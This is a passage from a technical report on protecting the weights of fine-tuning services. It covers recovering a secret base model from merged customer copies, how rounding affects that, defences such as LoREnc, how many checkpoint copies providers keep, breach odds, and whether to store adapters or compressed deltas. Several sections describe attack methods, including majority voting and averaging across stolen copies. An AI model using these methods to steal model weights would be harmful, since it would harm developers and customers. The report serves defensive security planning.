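Providers usually store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. The errors in the table are far smaller than BF16 rounding would allow, so Horwitz and colleagues almost certainly used copies in a more precise format.

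Rounding can erase much of a small correction. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, merged an adapter into Nemotron-3.5, an Nvidia model with 120 billion weights. In BF16, only 2.6% of the adapted weights changed, and the others rounded back to their base values. The merge lost 66% of the correction, measured by its overall size. In the version Nvidia publishes with some weights stored in eight bits and others in four, the merge lost 93% of the correction, and the adapted four-bit weights did not change.

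The update that survives rounding is no longer low-rank, which breaks the assumption behind Spectral DeTuning. It consists of scattered individual weights that each changed by a rounding step. This allows a simpler attack, in which a thief with three such copies could take, for each weight, the value that at least two copies share. The method can fail only where two or more copies changed the same weight. If the changes were independent, that would be about 0.2% of the adapted weights. The real figure would be higher, since rounding lets small weights change more easily in every copy. This estimate is calculated from one experiment, and the attack itself is untested.

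Sandha and colleagues deliberately kept their correction small, and an ordinary customer's fine-tuning job may change many more weights. If the corrections are large compared with the rounding step, the rounding errors behave more like random noise. Averaging eight copies would reduce that noise to about a tenth of a step, and the thief could then round each average to the nearest stored value. Spectral DeTuning might therefore still recover most of a BF16 base exactly, but this also needs testing.

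Storing merged models in four bits can make it trivial for a thief to recover the base model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-QLoRA*, merged an adapter into a four-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B and converted the result back to four bits. Accuracy at sorting bank customers' questions fell from 93.0% to 55.6%. The four-bit format can store the base weights exactly, so rounding the merged weights to four bits tends to restore the base. *EpiLoRA* (2026) describes the same effect, in which an adapter's change to a weight survives only if it is larger than half the gap between storable values. A provider that merged this way would be storing something close to the base in every customer's file, though customers would soon complain that their fine-tuning had disappeared.

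Li and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the customer's changes but exposes the base just as much. Their four-bit formats store a code for each weight and a shared scale for each small block of weights. They train only the scales and leave the codes unchanged, which makes merging lossless. As a result, about 90% of the bytes in every merged copy are identical to those in the base, and a thief needs to recover only the original scales.

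If the provider instead merges in BF16 and then compresses the result to four bits, every copy loses the finer digits of its weights, and a thief can recover only an approximation of the base model.

### Full fine-tunes

Spectral DeTuning does not work on full fine-tunes. The correction can have full rank, so each copy of the 4,096-wide matrix supplies 16,777,216 numbers and adds just as many unknowns. However many copies the thief collects, there are 16,777,216 more unknowns than known numbers, one for each entry in the base matrix. Horwitz and colleagues left this case open and thought it was probably the hardest. The published method therefore cannot recover the base model from the full-rank versions of Amazon's Nova models.

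Rounding might weaken this protection, at least for reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) compared BF16 snapshots of a small Qwen model after consecutive training steps and found that more than 99.4% of the weights were identical. The training software keeps a more precise master copy, where tiny updates add up until a weight rounds to a different BF16 value. The share of weights still equal to the base after a whole job could therefore be much lower. If it stayed high, taking the most common value for each weight would work on full fine-tunes too.

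### Scrambling the copies

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024. *LoREnc* (2026) tested one directly against Spectral DeTuning. It protects the weights with a secret low-rank key derived from the base model, and the attacker's error stayed high even with a large collection of adapters. Random keys failed, as did keys derived from the adapter alone. The defence added only 0.2% to running time on part of Stable Diffusion 1.5. But a provider that serves the model has to store the key, and a thief who takes it along with the copies still gets the base model.

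Another idea is to scramble each copy's weights differently while preserving its behaviour, so that the copies no longer line up. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) covers several such schemes. They were designed to stop people from combining published models, not to hide a base, and they may hide one badly. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) found that the changes from fine-tuning are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the base weights, so a scrambled copy is almost identical to a scrambled base. An attacker who has the original base can work out the scrambling by matching the copy to it, and then undo it.

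A thief trying to recover a secret base model has no original to match the scrambled copies against. They could try matching the copies to each other, since each is nearly the same base model underneath. That might align the copies well enough to run Spectral DeTuning on them, but the recovered base would itself be scrambled, so stolen adapters wouldn't fit it.

### What recovery adds to the theft

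Anyone who can attempt this attack has already stolen several complete models, so the developer has lost most of what it wanted to protect. Recovering the base model reverses the effects of fine-tuning, including any damage to general abilities. For many purposes, a thief could instead use the best stolen copy or train one further. VentureBeat describes a researcher who made OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b behave more like a base model without recovering its original weights.

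Horwitz and colleagues were mostly worried about safety. If a developer used LoRA to make a model safe and released several versions, an attacker could combine them to recover the unsafe original. This matters less for a fine-tuning service, where customers normally start from a model that already has its safety training. A thief who combined several copies would recover that model with its safeguards in place, and could have removed the safeguards from any one copy without recovering the base model.

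Recovery also makes stolen adapters fully usable. If a thief steals five merged copies and ten thousand adapters, recovering the base model lets them combine it with each adapter to get all ten thousand customers' models as well. Without recovery, the thief could add an adapter to another customer's merged copy, but the result would mix the two customers' training and probably work less well.

Customers whose copies were merged lose some privacy too. Subtracting the recovered base from a merged copy isolates that customer's correction, even if the provider has deleted the adapter. The thief can then use membership inference at full strength and estimate the size of the customer's dataset with the method from *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of datasets behind a fine-tuned model by following a path from the base weights to the fine-tuned ones, though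 its tests used small, old models such as GPT-2. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares base and fine-tuned weights to find out what fine-tuning changed, and warns that the same comparison can help someone bypass a model's safety mechanisms.

A provider therefore gains little by guarding the base model more strictly than the merged copies made from it. The number of copies stolen matters less than one might expect, because a single copy is already a working model and three to a dozen may be enough to recover the base.

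## Counting the copies that customer fine-tuning creates

Since a thief needs only one copy, a provider has to know how many copies exist and where. A single fine-tuning job can leave half a dozen files of weights, and a service with a few thousand customers can accumulate tens of thousands. Adapters might all fit on one large hard disk, but complete copies could fill hundreds. The risk of theft depends less on the number of files than on how many places they are stored in and which accounts can read them.

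### One job at Microsoft

Suppose the insurer with the claims letters fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through Microsoft and asks for five epochs. Microsoft saves a checkpoint after each one. The fifth is the finished model, and the insurer can also deploy the third and fourth. Microsoft does not say whether it deletes the first and second or just stops offering them. The insurer also pauses the job once to check its progress, which produces another checkpoint.

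A team in the insurer's Swedish office then copies the finished model into its own Azure subscription, using a feature Microsoft introduced in August 2025. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, 2025) explains that the copy is independent of the original. The Swedish team can train it further, and it remains if head office deletes the original.

Finally, the insurer deploys the model using the cheaper "Global Standard" option, which allows Microsoft to store the custom weights temporarily outside the insurer's geography.

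| Step | Weight files it adds |
|---|---|
| Five epochs of training | 5, or 3 if Microsoft deletes the earliest two |
| One pause | 1 |
| One copy to another subscription | 1 |
| One Global Standard deployment | At least 1, temporarily |

That makes at least six files, or eight if Microsoft keeps every epoch. The training options may add more. Microsoft recommends "Global" training, which copies data and weights to another region, but it doesn't specify whether these are the base weights, the customer's weights or both. The "Developer" option uses idle machines, so Microsoft may interrupt the job and resume it later, which requires saving the job's state somewhere. The insurer could also deploy the model directly into another region or another organisation's Azure account, which would require sending the weights to the machines there.

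Microsoft fine-tunes with LoRA, so every file in the table could be an adapter, even though Microsoft's manual calls a checkpoint a "fully functional version of a model". Product descriptions rarely make clear whether a file is a complete copy, so counting complete copies requires inspecting the files.

### Tinker and Amazon

Tinker's customers also choose the form in which to save a model, and Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* lists three functions for this. The save_state function stores everything needed to resume training, including Adam's running averages. The save_weights_for_sampler function stores only the weights, for running the model on Tinker, and save_weights_external prepares files for download. Each function writes to its own path, and the manual's examples use the name "step-100" for all three. A customer can therefore save the model from one point in a job as three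 separate files, and doing this at ten points produces thirty.

Once a customer exports a model, copies may multiply outside the service, where Thinking Machines can't count or delete them. The customer can turn the model into an adapter or a merged copy and upload either one to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. A customer can also publish a checkpoint within Tinker, which lets other users load it from its existing path. Publishing adds no stored file, but it greatly increases the number of people who can use the existing one.

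Amazon keeps tighter control of its Nova models. AWS's *Iterative Training* explains that Nova's weights are proprietary, so finished checkpoints go into "escrow" buckets in accounts that AWS manages. The customer's bucket receives only a manifest, a small file that gives the address of the weights. The bucket named "your-bucket-name" in Amazon's sample code for serving a full-rank model is therefore more likely a placeholder than a sign that customers hold complete copies of Nova.

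With the address, a customer can run the model, evaluate it or train it further. AWS suggests planning for three to five rounds of training. A typical project starts with training on example answers and continues with reinforcement fine-tuning. Each round starts from the previous checkpoint and leaves a new one. Customers have a reason to keep the old checkpoints, because a new round sometimes makes the model worse and they need to go back. Customers can't switch between LoRA and full-rank training partway through, so a five-round project with full-rank training leaves five complete copies of a closed model. Amazon keeps these copies until the customer deletes them.

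Moving the model to Bedrock, Amazon's simpler service for customising and running models, may create more copies. AWS's command for creating a Bedrock model from a Nova checkpoint probably leaves the original in escrow. A Bedrock model initially works only in the region and account where it was created. According to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region*, customers can copy it to other regions, and anyone who receives a shared model must copy it before using it. So sharing a model adds a copy on Bedrock but not on Tinker.

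Companies that run their own training software can accumulate files faster still. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* says that the software keeps all intermediate checkpoints unless the user sets a limit, so a 10,000-step job that saves every 500 steps would leave 20 checkpoints. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to store large collections of models, notes that large training pipelines often keep many checkpoints with complete weights. Some may keep every checkpoint so that engineers can trace how a model developed.

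### Copies made to run the model

A machine has to load a model's weights before it can answer requests, so running a customer's model creates copies beyond those in storage. The point at which the provider applies the adapter determines how many of these copies are complete customised models.

Fireworks' *Deploying Trained Models* describes two ways to deploy adapters. In a "live merge", Fireworks combines one adapter with the base weights when the deployment starts, and runs the result as a standalone model. In "multi-LoRA", several adapters share one running base model. Sharing makes better use of the hardware, but Fireworks warns that it reduces performance and recommends it only to customers with several fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

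A provider could therefore store only adapters and still have thousands of merged copies in memory. If 1,000 customers each ran a live-merged model on two machines, there would be 2,000 complete customised models, and a list of stored files would include none of them. With multi-LoRA, each machine would hold one unmodified base model, however many adapters it served. Copies in memory disappear when the machine shuts down, but an attacker who controls the machine can read them while it runs. At Fireworks, this risk mainly affects the customers, since most of the base models are public. If a provider's base model is secret, an attacker could steal it from any serving machine they control, whichever method the provider uses.

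The base model also needs to be stored near the machines that run it. According to Hugging Face, when Microsoft adds one of its models to the Foundry catalogue, Microsoft downloads the weights once, then stores them in each region where it serves the model. Providers probably handle closed models similarly, because sending hundreds of gigabytes across an ocean whenever a machine starts would be slow.

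Backups are harder to count. Cloud storage usually keeps redundant data in several buildings so that a fire or failed disk does not destroy a file, and a provider may also make separate backups. Neither AWS's guide to iterative training nor Thinking Machines' guide to checkpoints mentions backups of customer models. The totals below exclude backups, so they are probably too low.

### A service with 5,000 customers

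Suppose a service has 5,000 customers, each customer runs four jobs, and the provider keeps three checkpoints from each job:

5,000 × 4 × 3 = 60,000 files

These assumptions are modest. Four jobs is in the middle of the range Amazon suggests for a single project, and three checkpoints is half of the six or more that the insurer's job left at Microsoft.

Suppose also that every customer fine-tunes Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70.55 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a complete copy takes up 141.1 gigabytes, and 60,000 copies take up about 8.5 million gigabytes (8.5 petabytes).

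For a matrix with d rows and k columns, an adapter of rank r contains r × (d + k) numbers. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each with seven such matrices. Four belong to the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, and the other three process each word separately.

| Matrix | Rows × columns | d + k |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 8,192 × 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Key | 1,024 × 8,192 | 9,216 |
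| Value | 1,024 × 8,192 | 9,216 |
| Attention output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Gate | 28,672 × 8,192 | 36,864 |
| Up | 28,672 × 8,192 | 36,864 |
| Down | 8,192 × 28,672 | 36,864 |
| **Sum for one layer** | | **161,792** |

At rank 16, the whole adapter contains 16 × 161,792 × 80 = 207,093,760 numbers, which take up 0.41 gigabytes at two bytes each. All 60,000 adapters take up about 25 terabytes, and one copy of the base model adds 0.14 terabytes.

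Files that allow training to resume are larger. If the software stores each of Adam's two running averages in four bytes, every trained weight needs ten bytes instead of two. The next table compares these cases and a much smaller kind of adapter.

| What each file contains | One file | 60,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Complete weights | 141 GB | 8.5 PB |
| Complete weights and Adam's averages | 706 GB | 42 PB |
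| Rank-16 adapter for all seven matrices | 0.41 GB | 25 TB, plus the base |
| The same adapter and Adam's averages | 2.1 GB | 124 TB, plus the base |
| Rank-4 adapter for query and value only | 0.016 GB | 1 TB, plus the base |

The smallest adapter uses the same settings as *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which reduced a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People still quote that 10,000-fold reduction, but it depended on a rank of four and on adapting only two matrices per layer. With rank-16 adapters for all seven matrices in each layer of Llama 3.3 70B, the reduction is about 340-fold, which is still large and probably explains much of LoRA's popularity with providers.

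Most real services would store a mixture of adapters and complete copies. If 1% of the 60,000 files were complete copies, those 600 files would take up 85 terabytes, more than three times as much as all the adapters. They would also be the only stored files that a thief could run without also obtaining the base model. A provider that reports one total for "customer models" hides the number of complete copies, which is the figure its security team most needs.

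Even one customer who trains very large models could change the totals. Fireworks' *Own Your AI* offers full fine-tuning of models as large as Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, each copy is two terabytes. A customer who keeps three checkpoints from each of four jobs would need 24 terabytes, almost as much as the 60,000 adapters for Llama.

### Counts from real services

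OpenAI has published one of the few figures for a closed service. Its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024, about eight months after fine-tuning opened for GPT-3.5. Even the lowest reading, 200,000 models, is ten times the 20,000 jobs in the example. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000 organisations, each had trained more than 20 models on average. A few heavy users may account for most of the models, but the example's four jobs per customer looks cautious.

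The same announcement introduced a checkpoint for every epoch, so each later job probably left more files. However, OpenAI counted models that customers had trained, and customers may have deleted some of them. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for October 23, 2026. It defines a shutdown as the end of access, which leaves open whether it also deletes the files.

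Microsoft counted only hundreds of customers for fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which suggests a lower total, though these are just two of its models. With 500 customers and the same habits, the example would give 6,000 files. The real number at a large provider could easily be ten times higher or lower than 60,000.

Hugging Face offers far more data, because anyone can inspect its public collection. Lan and colleagues found that by 2025, fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of its models and 99.1% of the storage those models used. There were therefore about 250 fine-tuned models for every base model, and an average fine-tuned model took up a little under half as much space as an average base model. Adapters are much smaller than that, so complete copies must take up a large share of the storage, as Lan and colleagues also report.

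Hugging Face's total storage, including datasets, rose from 0.28 petabytes in 2023 to more than 76 at the end of 2025, then doubled over the next five months. Lan and colleagues cite the company's forecast that the total will pass 1,000 petabytes by the end of 2026. Growth would have to accelerate sharply to reach that, since doubling every five months would bring the total to only about 400.

These figures help check the example's assumptions about size. Lan and colleagues tested their storage system on 2,890 models sampled at random from common families such as Llama and Qwen. The models took up 44.86 terabytes in total, or about 15.5 gigabytes each, equivalent to roughly 8 billion weights at two bytes per weight. If the 60,000 files were complete copies of this size, they would need a little under one petabyte. The example reaches 8.5 petabytes largely because it assumes a 70-billion-weight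 model.

Nearly a quarter of the tensors (the grids of numbers that make up a model) were exact duplicates of others in the sample, and removing them saved about a tenth of the space. Some of the duplicates are probably base weights that fine-tuning left unchanged.

### Why a public hub is an imperfect guide

Hugging Face's 99.6% figure is less informative about a closed service than it looks, because almost any popular fine-tuning service would match or exceed it, whether or not the service was secure. For example, Microsoft's manual lists eleven models that customers can fine-tune. If customers made 20,000 models from these, fine-tuned models would account for more than 99.9% of the total.

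The storage figure doesn't apply to closed services either. People upload complete models to Hugging Face partly so that others can download and run them without assembling anything. A closed service runs the models itself, so it can keep one base model and thousands of adapters. Fine-tuned models might still fill most of its storage, but hardly any of those files would run without the base model.

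In other ways, a public hub may understate the problem. People upload the models they want others to see, while a fine-tuning service also accumulates failed experiments and intermediate checkpoints. Pricing can encourage customers to keep these. Microsoft stores fine-tuned models free of charge until the customer deploys them, so a customer saves nothing by deleting an abandoned one. But AWS charges its standard storage rates for Nova checkpoints, and Thinking Machines charges for storage beyond a free allowance.

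A public hub also loses track of copies once people download them. Closed services can prevent this. Microsoft, for example, does not let customers download the models they fine-tune through its standard deployments, and it reserves each model for the customer's own use. So a complete list of these copies is possible in principle, though Hugging Face could never make one for the models it hosts.

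The census itself is also somewhat uncertain. In March 2026, only 25.8% of Hugging Face's 2.75 million model repositories recorded which model family they came from, so anyone dividing them into base and fine-tuned models has to guess at some of the rest. The guesses would need to be very wrong to change the broad picture, but the figures are not reliable to the decimal place.

### Whether more copies mean more risk

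Not every copy gives a thief another chance, as a simple calculation shows. Assume that any one storage location has a 0.1% chance of a serious breach each year. This number and the others in this section are illustrative, since there are no public data on the real rates.

If a provider keeps weights in 20 locations, and breaches of them are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is:

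1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 0.0198, or about 2%

If it keeps all 60,000 files in a single location, the chance is still 0.1%. Applying the formula to files instead of locations would make a theft practically certain every year, which is absurd, because a thief who breaks into the location doesn't have to break in again for each file.

It also matters whether the 20 locations hold different files or the same ones. The last column below gives the chance of each breach multiplied by the number of files it would expose.

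| Arrangement | Chance of any breach in a year | Files exposed by one breach | Average exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One location holds everything | 0.1% | 60,000 | 60 |
| 20 locations hold 3,000 different files each | 2% | 3,000 | 60 |
| 20 locations each hold everything | 2% | 60,000 | 1,200 |

Dividing the files among 20 locations doesn't change an individual customer's risk, because that customer's files are in one place either way, with a 0.1% chance of a breach. It also helps the provider avoid a breach that affects every customer at once. But if the files are complete copies of a secret model, the developer loses the model in any breach, and dividing them makes that 20 times as likely. A location with 3,000 merged copies would also give a thief far more than the handful needed to recover the base model.

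Copying all weights to every region is worse for both the developer and the customers. Features that copy weights between regions move a service closer to doing this, although each customer usually uses only a few regions.

These results support the advice to keep weights on few systems, but mainly for complete copies of closed models. A provider that fine-tunes only open-weight models has no secret base model to lose, so it could reasonably divide its customers' files among several locations to limit the damage from any one breach.

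### Shared weaknesses and access paths

Real locations are seldom independent. Twenty regional stores may run the same software and trust the same administrators, so one stolen password might open all of them. If every breach came from such a shared weakness, the chance of a breach would fall back to 0.1%, but each breach would expose all 20 stores. The names of Amazon's escrow buckets include the customer's account number, which suggests that there are thousands of buckets. The files in them may still not be well separated, because someone who could log in to the AWS-managed accounts behind the buckets might be able to reach many of them.

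A provider should count access paths separately from stores, because a single store can have many. An access path is any account, program or link through which someone can read or copy the weights. For example, Amazon's training, evaluation and inference services can all use the same escrow bucket, and every customer has credentials for its own models.

Compromised customer credentials could easily lead to more thefts than breaches of the store. Suppose 1% of the 5,000 customers lose control of their credentials each year, causing 50 incidents. If a thief can download all 12 of a customer's files with that customer's credentials, these incidents expose 600 files a year, ten times the average from breaches of a single store. If customers can use their models but not download them, the thief can only send requests until someone notices.

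Whether a provider should allow downloads depends on the base model. Tinker works mainly with open-weight models, so a stolen download exposes one customer's work. If the file were a complete copy of a closed model, any one of the 50 careless customers could expose the developer's whole model. Keeping Nova's weights in escrow may therefore protect Amazon more than using fewer buckets would.

### When the number of files does matter

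Having many files still creates some risk by itself, because people and programs make mistakes when they handle files. Suppose that one file in 10,000 ends up somewhere it shouldn't be, such as a test server or a folder with the wrong permissions. Among 60,000 files, an average of six would be misplaced, and the chance of at least one is 99.8%. Six stray adapters would be a problem for six customers, but each stray copy of a secret model would be an opportunity to steal that model from a location the security team doesn't watch.

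Large files also make a theft harder to spot. If the jobs are spread evenly over a year, the service creates about 164 files a day. If each file were a complete copy of a 70-billion-weight model, the service would produce 23 terabytes of new data a day, and stealing one 141-gigabyte copy would add only 0.6% to the traffic. Rank-16 adapters would total only 68 gigabytes a day, so an unexpected transfer of the 141-gigabyte base model would be easy to notice.

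RAND's level four relies on limits to how fast data can leave storage, and such limits work best when legitimate traffic is small. A provider that stores adapters could set a tight limit on its customer files without slowing anyone down. It would still occasionally need to send the base model to new serving machines, but could do so through a separate, closely monitored channel. A provider that regularly moves thousands of complete copies has to set the limit high enough to allow that traffic, and a thief could use the same capacity to steal weights.

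## Choosing how to store customer models

A provider with a secret base model should usually store each customer's model as an adapter, keep the base under separate keys and permissions, and merge the two only in a serving machine's memory, if at all. Adapters take up the least space, and a thief who copies only the customer store can't run them without the base. The main drawback is that full fine-tuning still gives better results for some jobs. The provider can store those models as compressed deltas, which need more space than adapters and sometimes lose accuracy.

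The table compares the options for 100 customer models the size of Llama 3.3 70B, with rank-16 adapters. It assumes the base is secret and the provider keeps it outside the customer store.

| Option | Storage, including one base where needed | Serving | Quality | What a thief gets from the customer store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copies | 14.1 TB | Full speed, but each model needs its own machines | Whatever the training achieved | 100 working models |
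| Adapters beside one shared base | 0.18 TB | Many models share a machine, with some slowdown | Equal to full fine-tuning for most jobs, worse for some | Adapters that cannot run |
| Compressed deltas | 1.0 to 1.9 TB if lossy, about 4.2 TB if lossless | Lossy deltas can share a machine, while lossless ones need rebuilding first | Exact if lossless, slight to severe damage if lossy | Deltas that cannot run |
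| Merged copies in memory only | 0.18 TB, plus 141 GB of memory for each running model | Full speed, but each model needs its own machines | Same as the adapter, apart from rounding | Adapters that cannot run |

### When adapters match full fine-tuning

A provider can refuse full fine-tunes only if adapters serve its customers about as well. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, provides much of the evidence that they do. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) for each setting. On small and medium datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, adapters learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and ended with the same prediction error.

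This held only when the adapter corrected all the layers. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even when a higher rank gave them as many parameters. Adapters also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, so a customer who reuses the full fine-tuning rate may wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work. In some tests, averaging each update over many examples hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help.

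The adapter also needs enough capacity for the dataset. Thinking Machines cites research suggesting that a network can store about two bits per weight, and estimates that memorising a text takes about one bit per token. At that rate, the 207 million weights in a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.3 70B could hold about 414 million tokens. A dataset of 50,000 records is large enough for AWS to recommend full fine-tuning, but at 1,000 tokens per record it would contain 50 million tokens, about an eighth of the adapter's capacity. By this rough estimate, many customers with datasets of that size could use adapters.

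Reinforcement learning needs even less room, because the information from each attempt at a problem is whether it succeeded, which is roughly one bit. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million numbers, and it did as well as full fine-tuning.

### Where adapters fall short

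Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning with adapters, and its supervised tests measured how well a model predicts text, not whether it completes a task. Better prediction doesn't always mean better task performance. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, taught small Qwen models to follow procedures with branching steps, such as booking travel or handling an insurance claim. On travel booking, a rank-32 adapter predicted unseen conversations better than the full fine-tune, with an error of 0.81 against 0.89, but performed the task much worse. It usually skipped steps or missed information before reaching the end of the conversation.

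The next table gives the average task scores, from 1 to 5, that an AI judge awarded over 200 simulated conversations per model.

| Procedure | Steps | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom technical support | 14 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

A second judge, from a different developer, also preferred full fine-tuning every time, though by smaller margins. Dennis and colleagues found that the best possible rank-128 approximation of the changes made by full fine-tuning would capture only 43% to 51% of them, measured by the sum of their squares. An adapter might still succeed, since a model might learn the same behaviour through a smaller change. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very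 different structures.

Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for their adapters. It was probably close to the best rate, since it was ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines recommends. But tuning can matter a great deal. Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT* compared both methods on Qwen3.5-9B with three artificial tasks that a program could grade. On one task, running short programs step by step, full fine-tuning led by 31 points, but tuning the learning rates eliminated the lead. On another, arranging chip components, more varied training data and a better learning rate closed the gap. A higher rank helped clearly only on the third, assigning processor registers, where it raised the share of valid answers by eight points.

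Full fine-tuning kept its lead only when a single model had to learn all three tasks with the training budget for one. It beat the best adapter by 4.29 points, down from 11.25 before tuning. With three times the budget, the adapter came out ahead. Fireworks AI, which sells both kinds of training, ran the smaller-budget comparison only once.

Recent results on reinforcement learning are also mixed. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen 3 8B on hard mathematics. A rank-8 adapter scored 78.1% and a full fine-tune 77.3%, a smaller difference than the variation between runs of the same method. At rank 128, the adapter's score fell to 4.7%, a drop Thinking Machines had not seen with the same model and a different training recipe. In a single run on logic puzzles, the rank-8 adapter scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning 19.1%. QuanTA, an adapter that builds its correction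 from a chain of small blocks of numbers, scored 20.6% while training less than 0.6% as many numbers as the model has. A provider could therefore offer other small adapters before resorting to complete copies.

Training on a large body of text is the most established reason for a full fine-tune. According to the summary of earlier studies in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B, while rank 256 matched it when training on instructions but not in continued pretraining. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), however, reports that when a one-billion-weight Gemma model was updated with news, higher-rank adapters matched or slightly beat full training and the smallest fell slightly short.

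A provider can reasonably refuse full fine-tunes to most customers. It could ask the rest to try more varied data, a tuned learning rate and a higher rank first, and to judge the results by completed tasks. Refusing also loses less business than it might seem when the base model is secret, because companies that retrain a model extensively, such as Thomson Reuters, are already choosing open-weight models.

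### Compressing a delta by discarding detail

When a customer does need a full fine-tune, the provider can store a compressed delta in place of the complete copy. Lossy methods keep only an approximation. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, describe one that works in four steps, which the toy model from earlier can illustrate:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. In the toy model, this leaves [[0.1, −0.1], [0.2, 0.1]].
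2. Record only whether each number is positive or negative, which takes one bit, and store the average size once for the whole matrix. Here the average is 0.125, so the approximation is [[0.125, −0.125], [0.125, 0.125]].
3. Subtract the approximation from the true delta, and keep the strongest patterns in the remainder as a pair of small matrices, like those in an adapter.
4. To run the model, add both parts to the base weights.

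An older method, BitDelta, uses the signs and average sizes without the correction in step 3. With this method, the toy model would output (3, 3.25) for the input (1, 1), close to the correct (3, 3.3).

Storing one base model and K compressed deltas takes (1 + ρK) times the space of one full model, where ρ is the size of a compressed delta as a fraction of the full model. Storing each weight's delta in one bit instead of sixteen makes ρ = 1/16, so for K = 100 the total is 1 + 100/16 = 7.25 model sizes. For Llama 3.3 70B, that is about 1.0 terabyte, compared with 14.1 terabytes for 100 full copies. D-QRELO's correction doubles ρ to 1/8, which raises the total to 13.5 model sizes, or 1.9 terabytes.

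The extra space can be worth it. Five models that developers had fine-tuned on very large datasets lost an average of 56% of their performance with BitDelta and about 6% with D-QRELO. One of these models correctly answered 88.9% of a set of school mathematics problems before compression, 39.2% after compression with BitDelta and 84.8% with D-QRELO.

BitDelta had worked almost perfectly in its original tests, on models with much smaller deltas. Li, Song and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 100,000 examples and on 14 million, and the average weight change was more than four times larger with the bigger dataset. Lossy compression therefore works worst for the customers with the most training data, who are also the most likely to need a full fine-tune. A provider would have to test each compressed model before deleting the original.

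Lossy deltas do help with serving, because several can share one base in memory. On an 80-gigabyte graphics processor, eight separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B didn't fit, but sixteen D-QRELO models took up 63 gigabytes. With four models, the time to generate each token fell from 129 to 52 milliseconds.

*Skill Weaving* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and compresses each full fine-tune into small low-precision matrices that run without decompression. It first moves what the fine-tunes have in common into the shared base. That makes sense when one owner has trained all of them, but in a service for many customers it would mix each customer's training into everyone else's model.

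### Lossless compression and the choice of reference

A lossless method restores every weight exactly, so it needs no quality test, but it saves less space. TensorDex, the storage system that Lan and colleagues built for public model collections, works on individual tensors:

1. It calculates a short code from the contents of each tensor, and stores tensors with identical codes only once.
2. It makes an eight-kilobyte fingerprint of each remaining tensor, from which it can estimate how many bits differ between any two.
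3. It picks the stored tensor of the same shape that should give the smallest delta, and uses it as the reference.
4. It compares the two bit by bit. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so many of the bits match, and ordinary compression shrinks the long runs of matches.
5. As new models arrive, it checks whether a different reference would now work better for some of the tensors.

On the sample of 2,890 models, this cut storage by 70.5%, from 40.1 terabytes (after removing duplicates) to about 11.8. A faster version saved 65.1%. A 70.5% reduction would shrink the 60,000 complete copies in the earlier example from 8.5 petabytes to 2.5, still a hundred times the space adapters would need.

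The storage saved by deltas depends heavily on the choice of reference model. For five versions of Qwen2.5-3B, storing every delta relative to the original base saved 29%, while choosing the best reference for each version saved 47%, because some fine-tuned models are closer to one another than to the base.

Compressing each model against the best available reference creates a security problem for a fine-tuning service, because the best reference for one customer's model may be another customer's model. If the second customer revokes the key to its files, the first customer's model becomes unreadable too. The second customer's model also becomes harder to delete. A provider can avoid this by using only the base model or the same customer's earlier checkpoints as references. This might not take much more space, since an earlier checkpoint from the same project would often be the closer match.

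The provider has to compress the weights before encrypting them, because encrypted data looks random and barely compresses. The compression software therefore needs to read both the customer's weights and the reference in unencrypted form, which makes it as sensitive as a serving machine.

A losslessly compressed model also has to be rebuilt before it can run, but this doesn't have to be slow. In Lan and colleagues' tests with Amazon's cloud storage, TensorDex rebuilt a model at 2.8 gigabytes per second, while uncompressed files downloaded at 3.4. When the reference tensors were already in memory, TensorDex reached 4.1 because it had less to download. At these speeds, a 141-gigabyte model would take 34 to 50 seconds.

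### Running many adapters on one base

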